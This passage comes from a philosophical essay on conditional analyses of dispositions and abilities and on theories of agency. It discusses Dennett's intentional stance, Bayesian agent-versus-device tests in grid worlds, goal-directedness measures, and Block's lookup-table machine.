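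Masks remain a problem for Lewis's analysis. The packed glass would keep its molecular structure when struck and still not break, so it fails his test for being disposed to break when struck. Lewis blames a careless description of the stimulus. A poison, for example, is something disposed to kill people who swallow it *without its antidote*, and he suspects that the choice between this description and talk of masks may be only a choice between ways of describing the same facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck but an unpacked duplicate is, then dispositions are not intrinsic, which conflicts with Lewis's treatment of the sorcerer case. *Lewis' Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) argues that a reformulation of his analysis can deal with masks as well as finks.

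Philosophers disagree about cases where the protection is part of the thing itself. A glass might have the usual molecular structure and also a built-in mechanism that would change that structure as soon as anything struck the glass. Lewis says it has two opposite dispositions, to break if struck and not to break if struck. Choi says it isn't fragile. A duplicate would have the same mechanism, so the test that worked for the sorcerer's glass can't settle this case.

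### Dispositions that depend on surroundings

Lewis uses an example without magic to show that dispositions are intrinsic. A man called Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he is dangerous to mess with because his very big brother is neither. Lewis thinks the disposition protecting Willie belongs to the brother, since its causal basis is in the brother.

Jennifer McKitrick argued in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) that some dispositions depend partly on an object's surroundings. One of her examples is a key that can no longer open a door after somebody changes the lock. An opponent can give the reply that Vetter imagines Molnar giving.

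Another of McKitrick's examples, vulnerability, is harder to explain away. Suppose a small island is vulnerable to invasion until an ally stations a fleet around it. Nothing on the island has changed, and a duplicate island without an ally would still be vulnerable. Yet vulnerability otherwise resembles fragility. It has a stimulus, a manifestation and an associated conditional, and an island can be vulnerable for centuries without anyone invading it.

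As Lewis could say, the island keeps an intrinsic disposition to fall to any invader who meets no fleet. But people don't mean this by "vulnerable", since the ally sent the fleet to make the island less vulnerable. By contrast, people don't pack a glass to make it less fragile. Ordinary words for dispositions seem to differ in whether the surroundings count, so the same sort of protection can mask one disposition and remove another. Even Martin's live wire may be more like the island than the glass, because household wires are live only while they are connected to a supply.

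Lewis knew that his principle might exclude some unexpected cases. If negative charge turned out to involve the state of a surrounding aether, he would have to say that electrons are not disposed to repel one another. He preferred that risk to being wrong about Willie. But one can agree with him about Willie and with McKitrick about the island, and conclude that Lewis's analysis covers only intrinsic dispositions.

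### Would she do it if she tried?

For abilities, the obvious candidate for the stimulus is the agent's own will. In *Ethics* (1912), G. E. Moore proposed that a person can do something, in the sense that matters for free will, if and only if she would do it if she chose to. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, describes how later philosophers extended this idea to all abilities and replaced choosing with trying, since people do many things without first choosing to do them. On the revised version, a person has an ability if and only if she would succeed if she tried.

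Both halves of this analysis have counterexamples. J. L. Austin gives the example of a golfer who misses a very short putt that he could have holed. He tried and failed, so it is false that he would have succeeded if he had tried. Yet a good golfer doesn't lack the ability to hole short putts just because he misses one.

A common reply distinguishes two kinds of ability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates with a trained tennis player. Miles from any court, without a racquet or a ball, she has the *general ability* to serve. Standing at the service line with both in hand, she also has the *specific ability* to serve, because she has everything she needs. A defender of the conditional analysis can say that it concerns only specific abilities, and that the golfer lacked the specific ability to hole that putt but kept the general ability to hole putts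 like it. However, the golfer stood over the ball with a putter in his hands and nothing in his way, so he seems to have had the specific ability too, like the tennis player at the service line.

Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer attacked the other half of the analysis. In Lehrer's example, somebody offers a man a bowl of red candy. He has a pathological aversion to it, perhaps because it reminds him of drops of blood, and he can't bring himself to reach for a piece. If he did try to take one, he would succeed, since his arm works and the bowl is in front of him. The analysis therefore implies that he can take one, but he can't, because his aversion makes him unable to try.

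Lucky successes raise a further problem for the conditional analysis of ability. In *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, Santorio discusses Anthony Kenny's case of a darts player, Clem, who reliably hits the board but can't control which part of it she hits. She is able to hit the top or the bottom of the board, but she isn't able to hit the top in particular or the bottom in particular. Suppose she aims at the top and the dart happens to land there. On the usual reading of conditionals, it is then true that she would hit the top if she tried, because she tried and hit it. The analysis therefore wrongly implies that she is able to hit the top.

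Some philosophers have proposed that abilities are dispositions. On Michael Fara's version, a person has the ability to do something in certain circumstances if and only if she is disposed to do it when she tries to in those circumstances. This helps with masks, since a pianist in handcuffs can keep her disposition. However, Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that such views inherit some of the problems of the conditional analysis. One might worry about the red candy case, for instance, because the man could well be disposed to take a piece whenever he tries, even though he can't try.

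### Can she try?

Chisholm responded in 1967 by adding a condition. Something is directly in a person's power only if some undertaking of hers would bring it about and nothing causes her not to undertake it. Kittle argues that this is too weak. Suppose the world is not deterministic and there is a 0.01 per cent chance that Kasumi will get a phone call at 1:05 telling her she has won a car. The call doesn't come. If she had tried to give her details at 1:06, she would have secured the prize, and nothing before 1:05 made it certain that she wouldn't. But it was not in her power to claim a prize she had never heard of.

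Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, in *Agentive Modals* (2017), revived the conditional analysis with a different addition. On their account, a person can do something if and only if there is some *practically available* action such that she would do that thing if she tried the action. The action she tries can differ from the one she is said to be able to do. For example, someone can open a safe because she can turn the dial to the right numbers. An action typically counts as practically available if the person could reasonably decide on it, given the goal. This explains why a stranger who doesn't know the combination can't open the safe, even though some sequence of turns would open it.

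The account applies the same condition to the red candy. If the man is so phobic that we can't entertain the possibility of his trying to take a piece, then taking one is not practically available to him, and he can't do it. Kittle replies that a person can have a phobia without knowing it. Such a man could deliberate, reasonably conclude in favour of taking a piece, and only then find that he was unable to reach for it. The account would wrongly imply that he can take one.

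Kittle thinks that no condition of this kind will work, because in these analyses, trying to do something means doing whatever one takes to be needed for it. Trying is then just acting under another description, so whether the man can try is the same question as whether he can act, which the analysis was supposed to answer. If the extra condition doesn't explain what it is to be able to try, there will be more cases like the red candy. If it does explain this, it is already an account of ability, and the conditional is unnecessary.

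Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan say they are not offering a reductive account, which would explain ability without using any related notion. Their proposal may still describe how people use the word "can", but it doesn't explain why taking the candy is available to most people and not to this man. The difference presumably lies in his psychology.

Kittle also objects that many things can do something even though they don't try to do anything. An asteroid can cause a mass extinction even if there is no one whose trying would bring it about. It is also unclear what would count as trying for a language model.

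### How often she succeeds

The missed putt and the lucky dart are both problems for the conditional analysis because it is based on a single possible attempt, which can go unusually badly or well.

Santorio deals with luck by requiring that some state of the agent be *causally sufficient* for the outcome, given the background circumstances. In his model of an expert darts player, her intention to throw determines whether she makes the correct movement. If she makes it and the circumstances are favourable, with no gust of wind and nobody pushing her, she hits the target. A beginner with the same intention may hit or miss, even in favourable circumstances. This resembles Lewis's repair, since the agent's own state has to cause the outcome. But the missed putt is a difficulty for Santorio's account. If nothing in the background explains the miss, the golfer's intention was not sufficient, so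 the account implies that he wasn't able to hole the putt.

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, analyzes ability in terms of many possible attempts rather than one. Simplified, her view is that agents have the ability to do something if and only if they do it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do it. The good golfer has the ability to hole short putts despite one miss, because he holes them in most such situations, while Clem hits the top of the board in too few to have that ability. Because proportions come in degrees, the view also fits the fact that one player can be better at something than another. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman had earlier proposed a similar analysis of dispositions, on which a glass is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which something strikes it. The packed glass counts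 as fragile because it isn't packed in most of those cases.

The man with the aversion is still a problem for the simplified view, because he takes a piece of candy in every situation in which he intends to. The view has to add that there must be relevant situations in which he intends to, and that for him there are none. Jaster discusses such "impeded intentions" and an "existential requirement", but any solution of this kind depends on which situations count as relevant. It is also hard to say what a proportion means when there are infinitely many possible situations. The required proportion also varies with the ability. A footballer who scores from one free kick in ten can score from free kicks, but a pilot who lands safely one time in ten can't land a plane.

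Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan similarly treat general abilities by asking whether their conditional holds in enough *normal* situations. Kittle doubts that there are always such situations. In his example, Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Neither kind of music is normal for memorising cards. People also ask about plainly abnormal conditions, as when a lieutenant asks whether a bridge will hold a company of soldiers marching in step. Kittle concludes that the speaker's intentions help settle which conditions matter. When Ann asks her brother whether their frail father can walk to the car, she means fifty metres on a flat driveway, and her brother understands this.

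### Whether an observer appears

The simple conditional analysis doesn't involve an observer. On this analysis, the glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and that can be true even if nobody is in a position to know it. Lewis adds a causal basis inside the glass. His unchanging glass would astonish an observer, but she is only something the glass could affect, and her expectations don't help make it fragile. McKitrick adds a thing's surroundings, such as locks and fleets. Those surroundings can include people, as when a face is recognisable because somebody remembers it, but then their memory matters, not any prediction about the face.

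The only person in Moore's analysis, or in the version that replaces choosing with trying, is the agent. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan require that she be able to conclude in favour of the action, but this is practical reasoning about what to do, not an observer's prediction of what she will do. Santorio appeals to causes, and Jaster to rates of success across possible situations. An observer could use any of these facts to make predictions, but the facts don't depend on whether anyone does.

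In some of these analyses, speakers help to settle which question is being asked, including how often is often enough and which conditions count, but they don't determine the answer. Once Ann has made clear that she means fifty metres on the flat, the answer depends on her father's legs.

A defender of the predictive account could still argue that the conditional itself depends on an observer. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, which Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan use, "if she tried, she would succeed" is true if she succeeds in the closest possible situation in which she tries, and context helps determine which situation is closest. If closeness reflected what people find it useful to hold constant when they make predictions, every conditional would depend partly on observers. That would be as true of "the kettle would boil if someone switched it on" as of any claim about what a person can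 do, so it would not show that abilities depend on observers in any special way.

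## Agency as what helps an observer predict

Analyses of ability in terms of trying apply only to things that can try, so they assume we already know which things are agents. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) addresses that question with a theory of prediction, which gives the observer a much larger role than those analyses did. It describes three strategies, which Dennett calls stances, for predicting what a thing will do.

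In the *physical stance*, an observer predicts what a thing will do from its physical makeup, the forces acting on it and the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the *design stance*, the observer ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will work as it should. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The same approach works for kidneys and hearts, which evolution designed. But the observer needs the physical stance to predict what an alarm clock will do when it is full of liquid helium.

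In the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants given those beliefs. She starts by assuming that it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A chess player reasons this way when she expects a computer not to take her knight because it would lose a rook by doing so. She often can't predict the exact move this way, but she can rule out most of the legal ones.

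Dennett's intentional strategy is to predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He holds that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively this way is a believer in the fullest sense. His subject is belief and desire, but several AI researchers have built theories of agency on the strategy.

### The lectern and the Martians

The intentional stance seems to work on everything. Dennett suggests that the lectern in his lecture room can be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Such an agent would stay put, so the stance correctly predicts what the lectern does.

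He replies that the stance gives us no predictions about the lectern that we didn't already have. We knew it would stand still, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

The lectern is an extreme case of a general problem. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some combination of goal and beliefs. For example, an observer can always suppose that the system believes it will immediately and permanently lose all hope of success if it does anything other than what it does. So acting as a rational agent with some goal would act doesn't distinguish agents from anything else. A theory of agency also needs a way to tell which attributions are better than others, and McGregor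 and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet provide one.

Dennett's reply about the lectern relies on what the intentional stance adds for the observer. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains that this leads to a further objection, that agency is then relative to the observer. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who can predict every movement on Wall Street from the motions of particles, without treating anyone as having beliefs or desires. If an agent is anything that an observer needs the intentional stance to predict, humans seem to be agents for one another but not for the Martians.

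Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something that is really there. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. He could have placed the order with countless other motions, or a different broker could have placed it, and the market would have carried on in the same way. In every case, somebody would have ordered 500 shares. A Martian who doesn't know this has failed to see a pattern, even though he has predicted every event.

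In a second example, a Martian and a human compete at prediction. They hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She says that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and should pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating an enormous number of interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. He can't understand how the human managed with so little information.

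Dennett notices a flaw in this story. A Martian who bets with a human is already treating her as having beliefs and desires. He concludes that any creature that theorises and communicates must take the intentional stance, at least towards itself.

His main point doesn't depend on the contest. An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it *would* succeed if she did is an objective fact. That the stance would succeed is a conditional claim about prediction, so it can be true of a creature nobody has ever observed.

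### Patterns and compression

To say that someone has missed a pattern, we need a test of whether the pattern is real. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, takes one from the mathematics of information. He uses pictures with ten rows of ninety dots, in which every row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, forming five black bars. Describing such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot, but a short instruction for drawing the bars reproduces it exactly.

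Dennett then adds errors. If nine dots are the wrong colour, the sender can give the instruction and a list of exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any dot, so the list takes about 90 bits, and the whole description is still much shorter than 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, even an ideal code needs about 730 bits for the exceptions. If half are wrong at random, the description is no shorter than listing the colour of every dot.

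On this criterion, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the item-by-item list, whether or not anyone finds that description. If someone wrote out the same dots as a string of hexadecimal digits, most people would see no order in it, but the order would still be there. Both sealed boxes from the first section also meet the criterion, because "It displays the sum" is shorter than a list of 10,000 answers, whatever is inside the box.

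Dennett's next example, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, is closer to the Martian case. It takes place on a grid of cells, each of which is on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, it is on at the next tick; otherwise it is off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly. In principle, such cells could form a general-purpose computer that runs a chess program, though it might need about 10¹³ of them.

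An observer who knows what she is looking at can predict this enormous grid by asking what White's best move is. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine. The physical prediction is never wrong, but it requires following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The chess description therefore lets her predict with far less computation, though not more accurately. Dennett thinks the Martians are missing something in this sense.

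An observer can also see a pattern without knowing what produces it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we find in people's behaviour also exists, with less noise, as structures in their brains. Dennett disagrees, and illustrates the point with pictures that show nearly the same black bars but come from a different process. A program with no instruction to draw bars scattered dots around five centres, then picked small windows at random and gave all the dots in each window the colour of the majority. An observer can still reasonably describe these pictures as bars, and on Dennett's view she can also describe a person as wanting an ice cream without assuming anything about how the brain stores the desire.

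The compression criterion makes agency partly objective, because whether a shorter description of some data exists is a mathematical question. But two people can find different patterns in the same data, for example when one prefers a simple description with many errors and the other a complicated description with few. Both can make money betting on what comes next if they allow for their expected errors.

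Dennett accepts that this can happen with people. Brown and Jones might attribute mostly the same beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella but disagree on some, even on whether she is going to kill herself. Each interpretation might predict her well over the years, with different failures. Dennett thinks there might then be no further fact about which beliefs she really has, and the observer could choose either interpretation. However, both interpretations treat Ella as an agent, so the example makes only the details of her mind indeterminate. Her agency itself would be indeterminate only if an equally good description of her left out beliefs and desires.

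*Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how much realism Dennett's account involves and proposes a stricter test: a physical system has a pattern only if a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having it. This should exclude interpretations in which the interpreter, rather than the system, supplies most of the order.

### Agents and devices

Dennett doesn't say how to calculate whether the intentional stance is worth adopting. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) shows how to calculate this in a small artificial world. It compares two descriptions of a system that takes inputs and gives outputs. A *device* description directly specifies which output follows which input, while an *agent* description specifies a goal and derives the outputs from what would best achieve it.

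A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because someone who says it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network trained to choose moves in the board game Go, is much easier to describe as an agent, because the agent description is that it wants to win, while a device description would be mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers.

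The observer doesn't know in advance which device or which goal she is dealing with, so she uses a *mixture* of each kind. For the device mixture, she gives every device description a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. She then works out how probable each description makes the observed outputs, given the inputs, and takes the weighted average, *D*. She does the same with the possible goals to get *A*. Before seeing any behaviour she gives the two mixtures equal probability, one half each. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives

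probability of agent = ½*A* / (½*A* + ½*D*) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

The odds in favour of an agent are therefore *A* to *D*.

In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves make 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, devices that always make the same move in a given situation. Devices may also vary their response to the same situation. An agent wants one of the four balloons, each with a weight of one quarter. It takes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

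A simpler case than any in the paper shows how the calculation works. Suppose the triangle moves right twenty times along an open corridor toward the red balloon, always with an empty cell ahead, and the other balloons lie behind it. If moving right is the only best move each time, the average of (1 − ε)²⁰ is 1/21, and the weight of one quarter makes *A* about 1/84. The device mixture starts by giving the four moves equal probability in this situation and updates those probabilities during the run, so *D* = (3! × 20!)/23! = 1/1,771. The odds are about 21 to 1 in favor of an agent, because the goal implied the triangle's direction from the start.

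In one of Orseau and colleagues' experiments, the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. They report each result as a negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of *A* or *D*, so a lower number means a better fit. The device mixture scores 18.16 and the agent mixture 11.31, so *D* is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ and *A* about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing *A* by *D* gives e^(18.16 − 11.31), or odds of about 940 to 1 for an agent.

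A clumsy agent can produce stronger evidence of agency than a skilful one. When the triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, the device mixture scores 83.53 and the agent mixture 72.04, so the odds for an agent rise to about 98,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon makes up for the poor route.

The method always compares two descriptions, and both may be bad. For a hundred random moves, the device mixture scores 141.64 and the agent mixture scores 144.11, which favors a device by about 12 to 1. But a model that gave each of the four moves an equal chance every time would have scored 100 × ln 4, or 138.63, which is better than either.

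### The observer's choice of models

In another run, the triangle seems to head for one balloon, but turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device mixture scores 64.49, and the earlier agent mixture, in which the agent's goal never changes, scores 92.14. With equal priors, the odds are about a trillion to 1 in favor of a device. Orseau and colleagues then use an agent mixture in which the goal can change at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). It scores 30.30, and the odds become about 700 trillion to 1 in favor of an agent.

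Both calculations used the same triangle movements, device mixture and equal priors. The overwhelming verdict reversed because the observer allowed for the possibility that agents change their minds.

The first observer seems to have had a bad theory of agents. People often change goals partway through a task, so a list of possible agents should include some that do. If the agent never switches, including them worsens the score by at most ln(*t* + 1) after *t* steps, which is less than 4 after fifty steps. This suggests that widening both classes of model might eventually produce a verdict that doesn't depend on anyone's choices.

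However, widening the mixtures without limit doesn't work. Suppose the device mixture includes every possible computer program, with shorter programs given more weight. Some of these programs can work out the best actions for a given goal, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by combining such a program with a description of the agent's goal. The program's length is fixed, so including it lowers the weight by only a fixed factor. The odds in favor of an agent therefore can never exceed a fixed limit, however long the observer watches.

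Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening this effect by also counting a program's running time against it. But this penalty doesn't count the planning in agent descriptions, so everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily, for example by doubling the length of the goal's description when calculating its weight. An observer has no basis in the system's behaviour for doubling the length instead of tripling it. They accept that the result is subjective in this sense, and that whether to call something an agent depends on the observer's prior knowledge and on how efficiently she can use each kind of description.

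MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how much better a goal-seeking model predicts behaviour than chance does, and leave devices out of the comparison. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it with probability 0.8. The best goal-seeking model gives the mouse's moves an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is equally systematic. A thermostat that always switches the boiler correctly would also score 0.69, but it is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues because they compare the agent description with a device description instead of with chance.

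*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The methods above do measure only this fit, but the conclusion is too strong. Once an observer has chosen which models to compare, the system's behaviour determines how well they fit. Anyone who applies the two original mixtures to the run toward the magenta balloon will get odds of 940 to 1, whatever they hope or expect.

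### A predictor with no use for agents

The formal version makes Nozick's objection more precise. Suppose a Martian knows the mechanism that moves the triangle. Her device description gives every step to the magenta balloon a probability of 1, and she is sure of that description before the run begins, so *D* is 1. If she still gives the two kinds of description equal priors and uses the same agent mixture, *A* is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the odds are about 80,000 to 1 for a device. The triangle therefore counts as a device for the Martian, although it counts as an agent for the human observer.

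On one view, something is an agent if the intentional stance is the observer's best way of predicting it. A good objection is that engineers could then stop a robot from being an agent by studying it. Orseau and colleagues can accept this, since they set out to define agency relative to an observer, but few people would accept that they themselves could stop being agents because someone had studied them.

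The objection has less force against the view in *Real Patterns*. However much the Martian knows about the mechanism, the triangle's route still has a short description in terms of a goal. But if having such a description is enough for agency, a thermostat qualifies too. Dennett accepts this. He thinks that simple thermostats shade gradually into systems with genuine beliefs about their surroundings, and that there is "no magic moment" at which such beliefs begin.

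Another response is to stop comparing predictions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead examines whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with reading it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. POMDPs are problems in which an agent has to act without seeing the full state of its surroundings. Whether the dynamics are consistent with such a reading does not depend on how clever the observer is. But McGregor and colleagues' result suggests that consistency alone is too easy to achieve, at least when only outward behaviour has to fit.

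### A rock in a pipe

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object to the compression approach with the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and so is optimal for reducing the flow of water. They argue that a method that considers only what a system actually does may wrongly classify such a rock as an agent. They also point out that when a system has very few possible behaviours, there is hardly anything to compress.

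The rock is much like the lectern. It can only sit there, so "it wants to block the water" predicts nothing that "it is a rock" doesn't. If its only possible output is to do nothing, both of Orseau and colleagues' mixtures give that output a probability of 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 1. This leaves undecided whether the rock is an agent, which is a poor result for something that so clearly isn't one.

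A defender of the predictive account can give a better reply by considering how the rock would behave under other conditions. If the pipe were wider, something that wanted to block the water would have reason to close the gap, but the rock would just let the water past. The intentional stance therefore gives wrong predictions about the rock when conditions change. Since Dennett requires the stance to yield many reliable predictions, he can deny that the rock is an agent. This reply doesn't work for a calculation based on a single observed run. It also brings the defender close to the definition preferred by Kenton and colleagues, that agents are systems that would adapt if their actions affected the world differently.

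Accidents are harder to exclude when a system has many inputs. One possible table box from the first section had a faulty memory full of random numbers that happened to be the right sums. The description "it aims to display the sum" compresses this box's behaviour as well as that of a box built to add, and it stays correct for every pair the keypad accepts. On the predictive account, the accident makes no difference. Anyone who thinks it should make a difference needs either the historical account or some fact about the inside of the box.

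### Why the stance should keep working

A description can fit everything a system has done so far and still fail to predict what it does next. If observers call something an agent because the intentional stance has predicted it well, that doesn't explain why the stance should work in circumstances nobody has observed. This matters for arguments about the dangers of AI, which often include the claim that a trained system will pursue a goal in situations very different from any in its training or tests, because the stance's past success isn't enough to support that claim.

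The run to the magenta balloon is a small example of the problem. If somebody moves the balloon and puts the triangle back at its starting point, an agent that wants the balloon will take a new route, but a triangle following a memorised list of moves will go to the empty cell where the balloon used to be. The odds of 940 to 1 don't count against a memorised list, because the devices in the experiment respond only to the cell in front and the last move, so none of them can store one. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds. It tries more complex environments and also considers the system's internal workings.

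A defender can answer that the definition always covered more than past behaviour. Calling the triangle an agent means that the intentional stance would still predict its behaviour if the balloon moved. The best evidence for this may well be how the triangle works inside or how it came to work that way. But on this answer, these facts are reasons to expect the predictions to succeed, and agency still consists in their success. Block takes the reverse position about the mind, treating performance as evidence of an underlying competence.

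If a system's internal structure explains why the predictions succeed, a structuralist will ask why that structure isn't also what makes the system an agent. The best reply for a defender of the predictive view is that very different structures can support the same predictions. People and chess computers may both protect a rook, though they may have no internal structure in common.

However, Dennett thinks that more demanding behaviour places tighter limits on how a system can be organised inside. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank if it were connected to different equipment. He imagines giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes its insides more complicated and leaves fewer other tasks that the same machinery could perform. He also argues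 that a system can't meet such demands just by adding parts, because each small increase in what it must handle tends to multiply the complexity required. The table box, for example, would need 10²⁰ entries to add ten-digit numbers. So although Dennett defines a believer by how well the intentional stance predicts it, he says this definition severely constrains what a genuine believer can be like inside.

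## Agency as internal organisation, causal structure or history

Structuralists go further than Dennett and hold that a system's internal organisation, rather than the success of anyone's predictions, makes it a thinker or an agent. The best-known argument for this comes from Block, who in 1981 described a machine that would converse as sensibly as a person without thinking.

### A machine with a reply for everything

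A judge and a machine exchange typed messages for an hour, as in the test that Alan Turing proposed for machine thought. The machine's programmers have listed every remark the judge could open with and stored one sensible reply to each, perhaps the one that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. Under each reply, they have listed everything the judge could type next, again with one reply to each, and so on until the resulting tree covers an hour of conversation. During the test, the machine only finds the judge's latest remark on the current branch and displays the reply stored under it.

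Block attacks a definition of intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. Block first makes the definition as strong as he can. He grants that someone could define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence, and he speaks of a capacity so that the definition also covers people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid.

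His argument has four steps:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. Programmers could therefore, in principle, write out the whole tree, and a machine that searched it would have the capacity to reply sensibly to anything.
3. This machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence on display would be that of the programmers.
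4. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

Someone might object to step 3 that "intelligent" just means able to respond in the right way, and that Block is giving the word a new meaning. He answers with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. Anyone who learns this stops treating his play as evidence of genius, without changing what they mean by "intelligent".

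*Behaviorism and psychologism* also considers an objection to step 4, which accepts that the machine isn't intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. One possible fault in that behaviour is that a tree recorded last year would contain nothing sensible about this week's news. Block replies that someone stranded on an island for twenty-five years wouldn't know the news either, but could still think.

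The most common objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences in an hour. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller, because it branches only on the judge's fifty remarks, but by the same arithmetic it would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies.

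Block answers that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every logically possible case, so an unintelligent machine that satisfies the definition would refute it, even if nobody could build the machine. He adds that the machine might be physically possible if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, since its tapes could then fit inside a head.

At a conference in 1978, Dennett suggested a better response, which was to define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly *without* a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. But as Block points out, this definition puts a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who adopts it accepts his conclusion. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If an intelligent system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not qualify, because our own minds may only delay it. If delaying it for long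 enough is sufficient, a cut-down version of his machine might pass a short test.

Block's answer seems right about the definition, but it gives no reason to suspect that an actual system is such a tree. No real memory could hold one, so a long, varied and sensible conversation is strong evidence that something else produces the replies.

He also concedes something to the predictive account, since he never denies that the machine has the capacity to reply sensibly. He contrasts it with a two-way radio, which also emits sensible replies but lacks that capacity, because a person at the other end has to hear each question. So if "can add" means only "would display the right sum", the box with the complete table can add. His argument helps a structuralist only if "add" means getting the sum in a particular way, as "think" seems to mean arriving at a reply in a particular way.

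Block extends the case from conversation to action. If a robot's senses deliver a finite number of different signals, as a digital camera's do, programmers could in principle store a movement for every sequence of signals. The robot would then act as a person would in any situation, and we could predict its behaviour from the intentional stance as well as we predict a person's. Someone who doubts that the robot is an agent has to say what it lacks. Block says only that its processing lacks "richness". He doesn't require all thinkers to work alike, and would count Martians with a very different psychology from ours as intelligent.

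### Acting for oneself

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) derive three conditions for agency from a loose description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment.

The first is *individuality*: the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A living cell does this by building and repairing its own membrane, but a gas in a canister doesn't, because the canister sets its limits. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an observer can't supply this boundary. An observer is also an agent, so if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, each observer would need another, without end. However, this shows only that some agents, not necessarily all, must be individuals without an observer's help.

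An agent must also be the source of its activity, a condition they call *interactional asymmetry*. It is hard to state exactly. A gliding bird is acting even though the wind supplies most of the energy. Someone who dives off a cliff moves through the air in much the same way as someone who falls off it, so statistics about the movement would hardly distinguish them. The difference is that the diver's own muscles changed her situation from standing on rock to falling. Barandiaran and colleagues express this with three equations. Two describe how the state of the system, S, and the state of its environment, E, affect each other:

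dS/dt = f(S, E) and dE/dt = g(S, E).

The first two equations treat both sides alike and depend on constraints such as the rock under the diver's feet. The third equation, Δp = h(S), describes the system changing one of these constraints, p, because of its own state. This equation needs to hold only at certain times, such as the moment of the jump.

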